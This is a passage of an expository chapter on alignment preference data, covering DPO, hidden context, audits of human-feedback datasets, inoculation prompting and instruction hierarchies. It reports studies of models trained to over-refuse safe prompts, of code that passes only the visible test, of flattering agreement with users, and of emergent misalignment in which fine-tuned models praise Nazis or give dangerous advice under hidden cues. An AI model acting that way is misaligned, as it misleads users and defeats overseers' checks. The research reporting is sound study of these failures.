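$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the fine-tuned model that training started from. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

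Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. For any given reward, the model that maximises the objective above has a known form. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this last term cancels, which leaves a loss on the language model itself:

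$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The model starts out identical to its reference, so all pairs initially have the same weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Rafailov's team used for dialogue and that later audits copied, if training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted chance of the preferred response winning rises only from 50% to 53%.

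DPO and reward-model training use the same three stored fields, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Switching from one method to the other therefore can't recover information missing from those fields.

### What the click leaves out

In one comparison on the painkiller question, the rejected reply might recommend twice the safe dose, while in another it might contain a spelling mistake. The two records don't show which error matters more.

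A Bradley–Terry model can infer the strength of a preference only from how consistently people express it. If 90% of judges prefer one answer, the fitted gap in reward is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and if they split evenly the gap is zero. Nearly everyone spots a spelling mistake, but half the judges might miss a wrong dose, so the gap could be larger for the spelling mistake. If each pair gets only one judgement, the model can only estimate even the level of agreement from similar pairs.

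The record also leaves out who the chosen answer was better for. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, someone asks what else there is to do in San Diego. One reply suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other shops and craft beer. Yeh and colleagues use this pair to illustrate a choice that depends on who is travelling. In another of their examples, the choice depends on what the judge values. A user with a collection of e-books wants a program that reads them aloud. The chosen reply asks about the user's budget, while the rejected one names a program straight away. A judge who values precision would prefer the chosen reply, but one in a hurry would prefer the rejected one.

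Comparisons also leave out the reason for a choice, and a model can easily learn the wrong one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that in the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than responses that didn't, even though three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the team concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these choices might still mark down a response for mentioning sustainability when the user has asked about it.

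### When nobody records who was judging

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in such cases. They call anything that affects a judgement but doesn't reach the model "hidden context", such as the judge's identity, income or the instructions they received. They show that the learned ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

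The theorem assumes an idealised learner with unlimited comparisons, in which every pair of answers appears equally often. The reward model can represent any set of scores, and its training includes a small penalty on large scores so that there is always a single best fit. Real datasets are finite and contain responses sampled from models, so they meet these conditions only roughly. The theorem concerns explicit reward models, but DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry model, so it presumably combines votes in much the same way.

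Suppose 60% of the judges are novices and 40% are experts, and they compare three answers to the painkiller question. Answer A gives a plain rule, B gives the rule and the dosing figures, and C gives only the figures, in clinical shorthand. Each judge reliably picks whichever answer is more useful to them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to novices (60%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value to experts (40%) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
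| Mean value | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sum of pairwise win rates | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Novices, who make up 60% of the audience, prefer A to B and B to C, and experts have the reverse order. A therefore beats B and C 60% of the time each, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, for a total of 1.0, and C beats A and B 40% of the time each, for a total of 0.8. (The definition in the theorem also divides by the number of answers and counts a tie of each answer with itself, which doesn't affect the order.) With a negligible penalty on large scores, the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. Further training on those rewards pushes the model towards A, which is useless to 40% of the audience, although B is nearly ideal for everyone.

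If the developer records the audience and gives it to the model, the novices' comparisons rank A first and the experts' rank C first. Everyone then gets an answer worth 1 to them. With this one extra field, the model could have learned from the same judges' votes to do slightly better than giving everyone B, the best single answer.

The example depends on judges always choosing the answer they value more. If their choices were noisy in the way Bradley–Terry assumes, with the values in the table as rewards, the sums would be 0.98 for A, 1.19 for B and 0.84 for C, and B would win. A novice would choose between A and B almost at random, since the two are worth nearly the same to them, and the votes would reflect that small difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by mean value if the hidden context adds an independent random amount to each answer's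 value, always from the same well-behaved distribution. Random lapses of attention might meet this condition, but the difference between novices and experts doesn't, because it raises the value of one answer while lowering that of another.

The same team also proves that no algorithm can fully solve the problem. If B's value were 0.1 instead of 0.9 for both groups, the mean values would be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, and B would be the worst answer on average instead of the best. Every judge would still vote exactly as before, so comparisons alone can't distinguish the two cases.

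The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. If the dataset also contains a fourth answer that everybody values at 0.8, slightly less than B, then B wins every comparison with it. B's total rises to 2.0 and A's only to 1.8, so B takes first place although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. As in other elections under the Borda count, voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the original example with three answers, if the experts claimed to prefer B to C, B's total would rise to 1.4 and they would get an answer worth 0.9 to them instead of 0.

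Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the model mention the grant less, which hurts poorer students far more than it helps anyone else. But the researchers point out that averaging values is not obviously the right rule either, because it gives a lot of weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

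### What audits of real comparisons have found

Shen, Sharma and Qin note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that researchers often train reward models on the same few public datasets. Flaws in one dataset can therefore spread widely. The helpful-and-harmless data is the most heavily audited, and by late 2024 developers had used it to train more than 200 publicly listed models.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined what a reward model had learned from this dataset. It scored 160,800 pairs with two versions of an open 435-million-parameter model, one from before and one from after training on a mix that included these comparisons. The earlier version's scores matched the human label on 57% of pairs, and the later version's on 74%. The later version therefore still did not match the human label on 26% of pairs, though it had seen them in training. On 8% of pairs, the earlier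 version had matched the label and the later one did not.

The team also had GPT-4 Turbo assess the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It rated 73% of pairs as no different on either measure. The last column of this table must refer to the remaining 27%, since the rates would otherwise be arithmetically impossible.

| Reward model's agreement with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human |
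|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

When the reward model consistently failed to match a label, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the label too. This suggests that dubious labels account for many of the failures, and Revel and colleagues conclude that noise in the data explains part of the mismatch. Another possibility is that the two language models share a bias that the human annotators lacked. The reward model also had weaknesses. When another model reworded a sample of the responses without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell to 71%, and the only measured feature with a significant effect was how positive the wording sounded.

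In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) annotated about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% avoided harm only because the model failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of punctuation. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher annotated each response, so the exact shares are uncertain. The crowdworkers had no definition of harm to follow, and some tried to get the model to discuss violent crime while others asked what it would write with alphabet soup. The dataset has no field to record such differences in severity.

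The team then used DPO to train three older models, with roughly 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters, on this data. With only the helpful half, the models refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. With the full dataset, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe prompts that looked risky. The smallest model refused 92% of safe prompts containing the term "African American" and only 30% of those containing "young". Terms for minority groups were more common in the harmless half of the data, and the model had apparently learned to associate them with danger.

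These refusal rates come from a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in replies about not understanding the request. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the smallest model's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful half. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be confusion that the model learned from those failed answers.

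Movva and colleagues analyzed seven datasets with a method that needs no list of suspected biases. They converted the responses into numerical representations and trained a small network to express the difference between the two responses in each pair as a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how the feature was related to a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. On average, about four active features per pair recovered two-thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. These are correlations, so they don't prove what influenced the annotators' choices.

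The datasets often contradicted each other. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between replies from different models, the strongest of these features was an aversion to refusals. A refusal lost 31 percentage points, though many refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. In the helpful-and-harmless data, going along with a violent or illegal request lost 14 points. Jokes gained votes on Reddit and LMArena but lost them in the helpful-and-harmless data. Developers commonly combine such datasets into one training set, which creates hidden context because the reward model isn't given the source of each vote.

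The audit also shows how much a dataset's picture of people's values depends on the responses annotators can choose between. Two of the projects, PRISM and Community Alignment, asked people to hold conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and they differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and those answers differed in content. If no answer mentions religion, the dataset can't show what annotators think about religious advice.

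### How much of the disagreement is error

Yeh and colleagues had people re-annotate part of the helpful-and-harmless data, then classified the reasons those annotators disagreed. In 37% of the disputed pairs, people applied the same standard with different thresholds, such as how much help counts as helpful. In 29% they used different standards, and in 28% the choice was a matter of taste. Irrelevant or false responses accounted for 4%, and mislabelling for only 2%.

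The last figure probably understates how common mistakes are. If the original annotator clicked on the wrong response, the new annotators would tend to agree with each other and contradict the label, so the pair wouldn't be in this group. Still, 94% of the disagreements come from differences in taste, standard or threshold that the data could have recorded. If these proportions hold more widely, collecting more votes of the same kind will make the average more precise but won't resolve much of the disagreement.

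When the new annotators agreed that both responses in a pair were bad, the main reasons were that both gave harmful advice (39%) or both contained false or irrelevant content (36%). The original crowdworkers had to pick one because they had no option to reject both.

### Repairs, and how far they work

The easiest fix is to give annotators more answer options. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding "both are good" and "both are bad", and they found that this let annotators express views that a forced choice would have hidden. Their evidence comes from re-annotation, and they didn't test how much the change improves a trained model. The Bradley–Terry loss above also can't represent a "both are bad" vote, so the developer would need to change the loss or leave those pairs out.

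Others clean the labels afterwards. In earlier work that Yeh and colleagues describe, a committee of reward models flagged labels that most of its members disagreed with, and models trained on the cleaned data did significantly better. This makes sense when the bad labels are accidental. In the painkiller example, though, it could make things worse, because a committee trained on everyone's votes would score A above C and might throw out the experts' votes for C as mistakes.

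Movva and colleagues corrected labels more selectively. In the LMArena data, they swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs where a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. After the swaps it scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere, though it still failed more than half the safety questions. The swapped labels record the researchers' judgement instead of the voters', and a developer who makes such changes ought to disclose them.

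Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model rather than the labels. Their model predicts a range of possible values for each response instead of a single number, and the range is wide when some judges rate the response highly and others rate it poorly. A cautious developer can then score each response by the bottom 1% of its range. The researchers tested this on the helpful-and-harmless data, where the hidden context is whether the judge was rating helpfulness or harm. They measured how often each reward model gave a harmful reply the higher score when the prompt was a jailbreak (written to trick a model into misbehaving), and how often it matched human labels on helpfulness.

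| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, average score | Both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of values, cautious score | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score roughly halved the failures of the standard model trained on both halves, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two points. All of this gain came from the caution, since predicting a range and using its average did worse than the standard model. Caution can also lead to poor choices when the hidden context is a difference between audiences. With the values in the painkiller example, the cautious score would rank B first, because its worst case is 0.9. But it would still rank B first if B were worth only 0.1 to everyone,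 because A and C are each worth nothing to someone.

Some methods try to recover the reasons behind annotators' choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose short principles that would explain a set of recorded choices, so that a developer can inspect the principles for biases. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found over one and a half times as many significant preferences as this earlier method, including LMArena users' votes against refusals, which the earlier method missed. They also compared their method's results with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature that the method had found in the same pair of responses, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. The inferred reasons therefore match better than chance, but they often miss what the annotator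 had in mind.

Annotators can also state their reasons at the outset. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person commented on a model's answer, the model produced several revisions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one that best reflected the comment. This needed a capable model. On a simple test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1.0%. The comments improved the demonstrations but were left out of the fine-tuning data, which contained only prompts and finished answers.

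Finally, a developer can fit the reward model to each annotator. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, while a strong majority preferred lists. Adjusting for this preference, using up to 16 conversations per annotator, improved predictions of the annotators' other choices by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single preference, which the team chose because personalising it carries little risk. They could make this adjustment only because the dataset stores an ID for each annotator.

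## Recording the context of a judgement

An annotator ID shows which votes came from the same person, but one person can want different answers in different situations. A nurse who prefers just the dosing figures on the ward might want a plainer, more gradual explanation for a relative at home. A model can learn that difference only if the records include the situation as well as the judgement.

### What a record has to hold

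Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgements. A judgement is basic if the person making it would apply it in every conceivable circumstance. The team suspects that many comparisons, perhaps most, require non-basic judgements from annotators. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. This would help explain why annotators can agree on as few as 65% of comparisons.

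Here are the three settings of the painkiller question, written out as records:

| | Public chatbot | Ward system | Pharmacy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks, in what role | A member of the public | A nurse on duty | A nurse on duty |
| Who bears the risk | The person asking | A patient on the ward | A patient on the ward |
| Purpose | To treat pain at home | To check a dose against the chart | To have the dose delivered |
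| Whose instructions apply | The developer's: no personal dosing advice | The hospital's: give exact figures | The hospital's: order only against a valid prescription |
| What is at stake | An overdose with nobody watching | A wrong figure that a colleague may catch | A wrong dose that reaches the bedside |
| Right response | The limit on the packet, a warning about other medicines, and a referral to a pharmacist | The figure for this patient, with any conflict on the chart | Check the prescription, then place the order or stop and ask |

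Let $z$ be everything above the last row. If the developer stores only the question $x$ and the response $y$, training spreads the model's probability over all three responses, as with the contractors who wrote for different readers. If the developer also stores $z$, the model can learn $p(y \mid x, z)$, a separate distribution for each situation.

Storing these fields doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. Suppose that nurses in the data always use the drug's generic name and patients always write "my painkiller". The model can then get every training example right from the wording alone, and it will give figures meant for nurses to a patient who uses the generic name. To prevent this, the data needs records with the same question but different contexts and different right answers. It also needs records in which the context changes but the answer doesn't, because otherwise the model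 may learn to base the dose on irrelevant details, such as the day of the week.

Nobody can cover every combination. With only two possible values for each of the five context rows, a single question would need 32 records, so a developer has to decide which differences matter most.

### The same code, with and without a reason

Purpose is the element of context with the most striking experimental evidence. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of bad conduct from a narrow task to unrelated topics. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiments and repeat part of them. The 2025 team fine-tuned models on three versions of a dataset of programming tasks:

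- In the insecure version, users ask for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without a warning.
- In the secure version, the assistant answers the same requests with sound code.
- In the educational version, the assistant's replies are the same insecure code, but the users ask for it and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security.

The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on the insecure version. For instance, it praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. The rate rose to 65% when the questions were worded to resemble a coding task. Models trained on the secure and educational versions showed no broad misalignment.

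The insecure and educational versions have identical target responses, so only the users' messages can explain the difference. The 2025 team hypothesizes that a teacher's request explains the flawed code without implying that the assistant is malicious. Without the request, one of the simpler explanations is that the assistant is malicious, and training moves the model towards behaving that way.

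Dubiński and colleagues found that the classroom control did not fully prevent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and again saw almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added a note to each question saying that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the note also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. With the same note, a model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave only 0.3%. The educational purpose stated in the training data had kept misalignment out of ordinary conversation, but in GPT-4.1 it had also become a cue for misalignment.

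### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use this effect deliberately. When a dataset teaches something useful but also contains a fault they can't easily remove, they can add an instruction asking for the fault to each training prompt, fine-tune on the unchanged responses, and remove the instruction when the model goes into use. Two teams independently developed this technique, called inoculation prompting, and published it in October 2025.

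Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. The team also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code data and to two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. In all three cases the broad misalignment fell sharply, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

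Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the fault less surprising. Suppose a model gives a flawed token of code a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 80% after a request for flawed code. The loss on that token is 4.61 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so in the second case training pushes the model much less to change its general behaviour. Their controls support this explanation. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws had no protective effect. In another test, the team first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

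Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four faults: code that passes only the visible test, reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive Reddit replies. The method reduced all four with little loss of the intended skill. With two of the four instructions they tried on the coding task, a model trained entirely on cheating solutions wrote more correct code than it had before training.

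They also found that an instruction that more strongly provokes the fault in the untrained model tends to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth case, a base model didn't follow the instructions at all and none of them provoked any cheating, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. This fits poorly with the idea that the method works only by making the fault likely in advance, although an instruction could make cheating slightly more likely without any appearing in the model's answers.

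The developer has to know about the fault beforehand to ask for it, and a small change in the instruction's wording can make it less effective. One instruction Wichers and colleagues tried told the model to behave as if the user's answer was right. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the protection. Two of their six models also became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

Neither team tested inoculation in reinforcement learning, but Anthropic has. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their production setting, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude models.

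Less reassuringly, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models they had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. This comparison is important because a prompt can also change the behaviour of a model without such training, as *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) points out.

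In another of their tests, the data contained 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, and the inoculation instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. With it, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also responded to the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

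The leftover effect is smaller when the training responses come from the model itself, as they do in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time when the team restored the instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Keeping the written reasoning in the training data also helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning typically includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, so it is a further record of purpose.

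### Cues that nobody meant to record

A model can also learn from details that its developer never thought of as context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other 80% were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

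The same thing happened when the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, rather than alongside it, reduced the rate with this instruction to 0.41%. But the developer would have to know about the cue to test for it. If every log in which a pharmacy agent skips the prescription check came from one ward's software, an agent trained on those logs might skip the check only when it sees that software's format, and pass every test written in another format.

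Standard inoculation also leaves a gap, because every example requests the fault and none shows what the model should do without that request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the fault. The clean examples have varied prompts, some neutral, some irrelevant and some forbidding the fault, while the remaining examples keep the inoculation instruction. The clean examples make up 5% of the dataset, and the team repeats them until they make up 25% of training.

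In all six combinations of model and fault that they tried, the fault appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than it did with standard inoculation. The models also retained more of the wanted behaviour on average. Repeating the clean examples accounts for only part of the gain. A comparison model trained on the same examples, equally often, differed only in the recorded context, with the inoculation instruction on every example, and it did worse on both measures.

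Putting a faulty example among the clean ones made the fault noticeably more common, while treating a clean example as faulty did little damage. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore leave it out of the clean set. The method doesn't remove the fault, and users can still bring it out by asking for it.

### Comparisons that reverse with the criterion

Comparisons can hold context too. The reward model from the previous section scores a response from the prompt alone, and with context the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

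$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,z,A) - r(x,z,B)\big).$$

Pitis and colleagues show why this might help by splitting a reward model's error into two parts. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in value between two answers in context $z$, and let hats mark the model's estimates. Then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|.$$

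The first sum is the reward model's error when the context is given. The second is its error in the probability of each context, weighted by how much the context matters. Suppose a plain rule beats bare dosing figures by 2 points for a patient and loses by 2 points for a nurse, and the reward model scores both cases correctly. If 60% of the people asking are patients but the model puts the share at 90%, it estimates the plain rule's average advantage at 1.6 points instead of 0.4. The whole error of 1.2 points comes from the second sum, and recording who is asking would remove it.

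To train and test models on judging answers in context, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 paired records. Each pair has one prompt, two answers and two criteria, and the better answer under one criterion is the worse answer under the other. For example, if the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, an answer with nutritional facts is better when the criterion is nutrition and history, and an answer about sales is better when it is economics. In a second version of the data, a short scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, replaces the criterion. A model that ignores the context can do no better than chance on these pairs.

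The table shows how often each model picked the right answer when given the context. The last column uses a test from *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024). The context in that test is a system message (also called a system prompt).

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | System message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
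| Same model after training on reversing pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The gain in the last column is the most informative, because it comes from data with a different source and format. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a small sample of the team's own labels, but the team had designed the pairs to be easy to judge for anyone who knew the context.

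Models still sometimes ignored the context. Without any criterion, the trained model agreed with user votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) 77.2% of the time. If a criterion asking for bad examples had fully reversed the model's judgements, agreement would have fallen to about 23%, but it fell only to 51.8%.

Finding the right context was also hard. When GPT-4 guessed the context behind each Chatbot Arena vote, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could see the vote before describing the context, though some of that gain probably comes from descriptions that reveal the vote. For five invented users, 32 of a user's past choices raised accuracy from 53% to 76%, close to the 80% reached with the user's actual profile. Personalisation helped far less with the real annotators of Community Alignment, though it covered only one preference. These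 models date from 2024. Newer ones may follow a stated criterion more reliably, but they would have the same trouble guessing a context that nobody recorded.

### System messages and house rules

Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to demonstrations. For each of about 66,000 user requests, they had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages describing users with different tastes, knowledge and concerns, and then an answer to suit each message. This gave 197,000 records. For preference training, they paired an answer that suited the message with one written for a different message. The rejected answer can be good in itself and wrong only because it doesn't suit the system message.

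One of their experiments separates the effect of the varied answers from that of the recorded context. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on generally helpful answers scored 3.9 out of 5 on tests with new system messages. Training on the tailored answers raised the score to 4.01 without their system messages and to 4.17 with them. The recorded context contributed about as much as the varied answers did, though neither effect is large. GPT-4 Turbo scored the tests and had also written the training data, so its scores may be biased towards models that imitate it. Human judges broadly agreed with it, rating the model trained on the full data as good as or better than a standard model of the same size in 75% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check all the synthetic data, and that a model this flexible may be easier to manipulate.

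Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, put safety rules in the system prompt. Each record holds a set of rules, a request, an answer that is better under those rules, and one that is worse. A game studio might permit graphic fights but not severed limbs, while a publisher for Arab and Islamic regions might exclude alcohol. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, their trained model wrote about one that serves juice, coffee and tea.

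The test score multiplies an answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer follows the rules and by −1 if it doesn't. A refusal scores zero, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Adding rules and worked examples to the prompt of a model not trained for this task gave only modest gains, and for GPT-4o mini it lowered the score from 0.281 to 0.222. Zhang and colleagues report large gains from training, including on rules absent from the training data.

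The main weakness is that anyone who can edit the rules can switch off the protections. Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, should submit rules, that the model's provider should review them, and that ordinary users should never have direct access to the adjustable model. These restrictions don't specify what the model should do when a user's request contradicts the rules.

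### Whose instruction prevails

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a conversation, usually with the developer's system message above the user and the user above text returned by tools. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a model carries out a given instruction, not which of two conflicting instructions it should follow.

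The training data includes simulated conflicts between instructions. Each record holds instructions labelled by source and a response that obeys the right one. If a hospital's system message says to place orders only against a prescription and a hurried nurse writes "skip the check this once", the right response is to check for the prescription. If the nurse asks for the reply in Spanish and the hospital has no rule about language, the right response is in Spanish. The data needs records without conflicts too, because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to treat users' instructions as untrustworthy in general.

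Wallace and colleagues introduced this training in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and three levels of priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five levels and finds a trade-off between general and specialised performance, with neither number of levels clearly better. It also tests a method that marks, inside the model, the source of each piece of text. This mostly changes how readily the model refuses and has less effect on its ability to pick the right instruction.

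Fixed levels don't work well in a hospital, where a prescriber outranks a nurse on some matters and both may write in the same message. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a number to each instruction and putting a rule at the top of the prompt that states which number takes precedence. The surrounding software can assign the numbers based on where each instruction came from, but someone still has to decide what number the prescriber gets.

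Models trained on instruction hierarchies can still fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models giving an unsafe user request more weight than the system message that forbids it. This may be partly because the training data leaves out some kinds of conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goals and constraints. If a hospital has asked for short answers, a user's request for a long one conflicts with a constraint. If the hospital has told the model to check an order and the user tells it to write a poem instead, two goals conflict. The team found no conflicts between goals in the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA.

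Fine-tuning two open models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, on such examples made them follow the hierarchy more closely on a wide range of realistic tasks absent from the training data. Their average score across eight benchmarks without conflicts barely changed. Adding the examples to the existing sets also helped. Chen and colleagues recommend including them even though real users seldom create such conflicts, which is a reason not to draw all alignment data from typical conversations.

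A ranking determines which instruction a model follows, but doesn't ensure that the instruction is good. If the hospital's system message contains a wrong dosing limit, a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will enforce it even against a nurse who has spotted the mistake.

### Norms for a role

A good ward pharmacist follows the norms of the job, and doesn't treat an instruction from management as final when it would harm a patient or put the matter to a staff vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system serving one person in a particular role should likewise follow the norms of that role, instead of that person's preferences or the norms of humanity as a whole. Someone has to work out those norms for a narrow system's task, while the target for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant.

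On this view, a crowdworker who marks one reply as less harmful is applying a standard of harmlessness. The vote is evidence of what that standard requires, not something the model should satisfy in itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think it is wrong to describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as recovering a person's "true reward function".

This changes how a developer would handle the disagreement between novices and experts over the painkiller answers. A reward model without context combines their votes by Borda count, as the previous section showed. A developer who starts from the role would instead ask what a good adviser owes each audience. If the record describes a patient at home, the developer would discard an expert's vote for an answer in clinical shorthand, because that vote applies the wrong standard. Without the context fields, the developer could not tell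 which standard a vote was meant to apply.

A developer would also want to know which values a model actually expresses in each role. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studies the values that appear in real conversations with a language model and arranges them in a hierarchy. Such an inventory could show whether a model stresses caution in medical conversations and brevity in coding ones, but the developer would need a separate norm to judge whether it should.

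One objection is that somebody must still choose the norms. A "good assistant" can mean one that respects a patient's right to exact figures or one that withholds them in case the patient misuses them, and patients' groups and hospital lawyers might well disagree about which. In nursing and pharmacy, professional bodies settle such questions after long argument and with some public accountability. AI assistants have no professional body as established as these, so in practice the developer or the paying customer decides.

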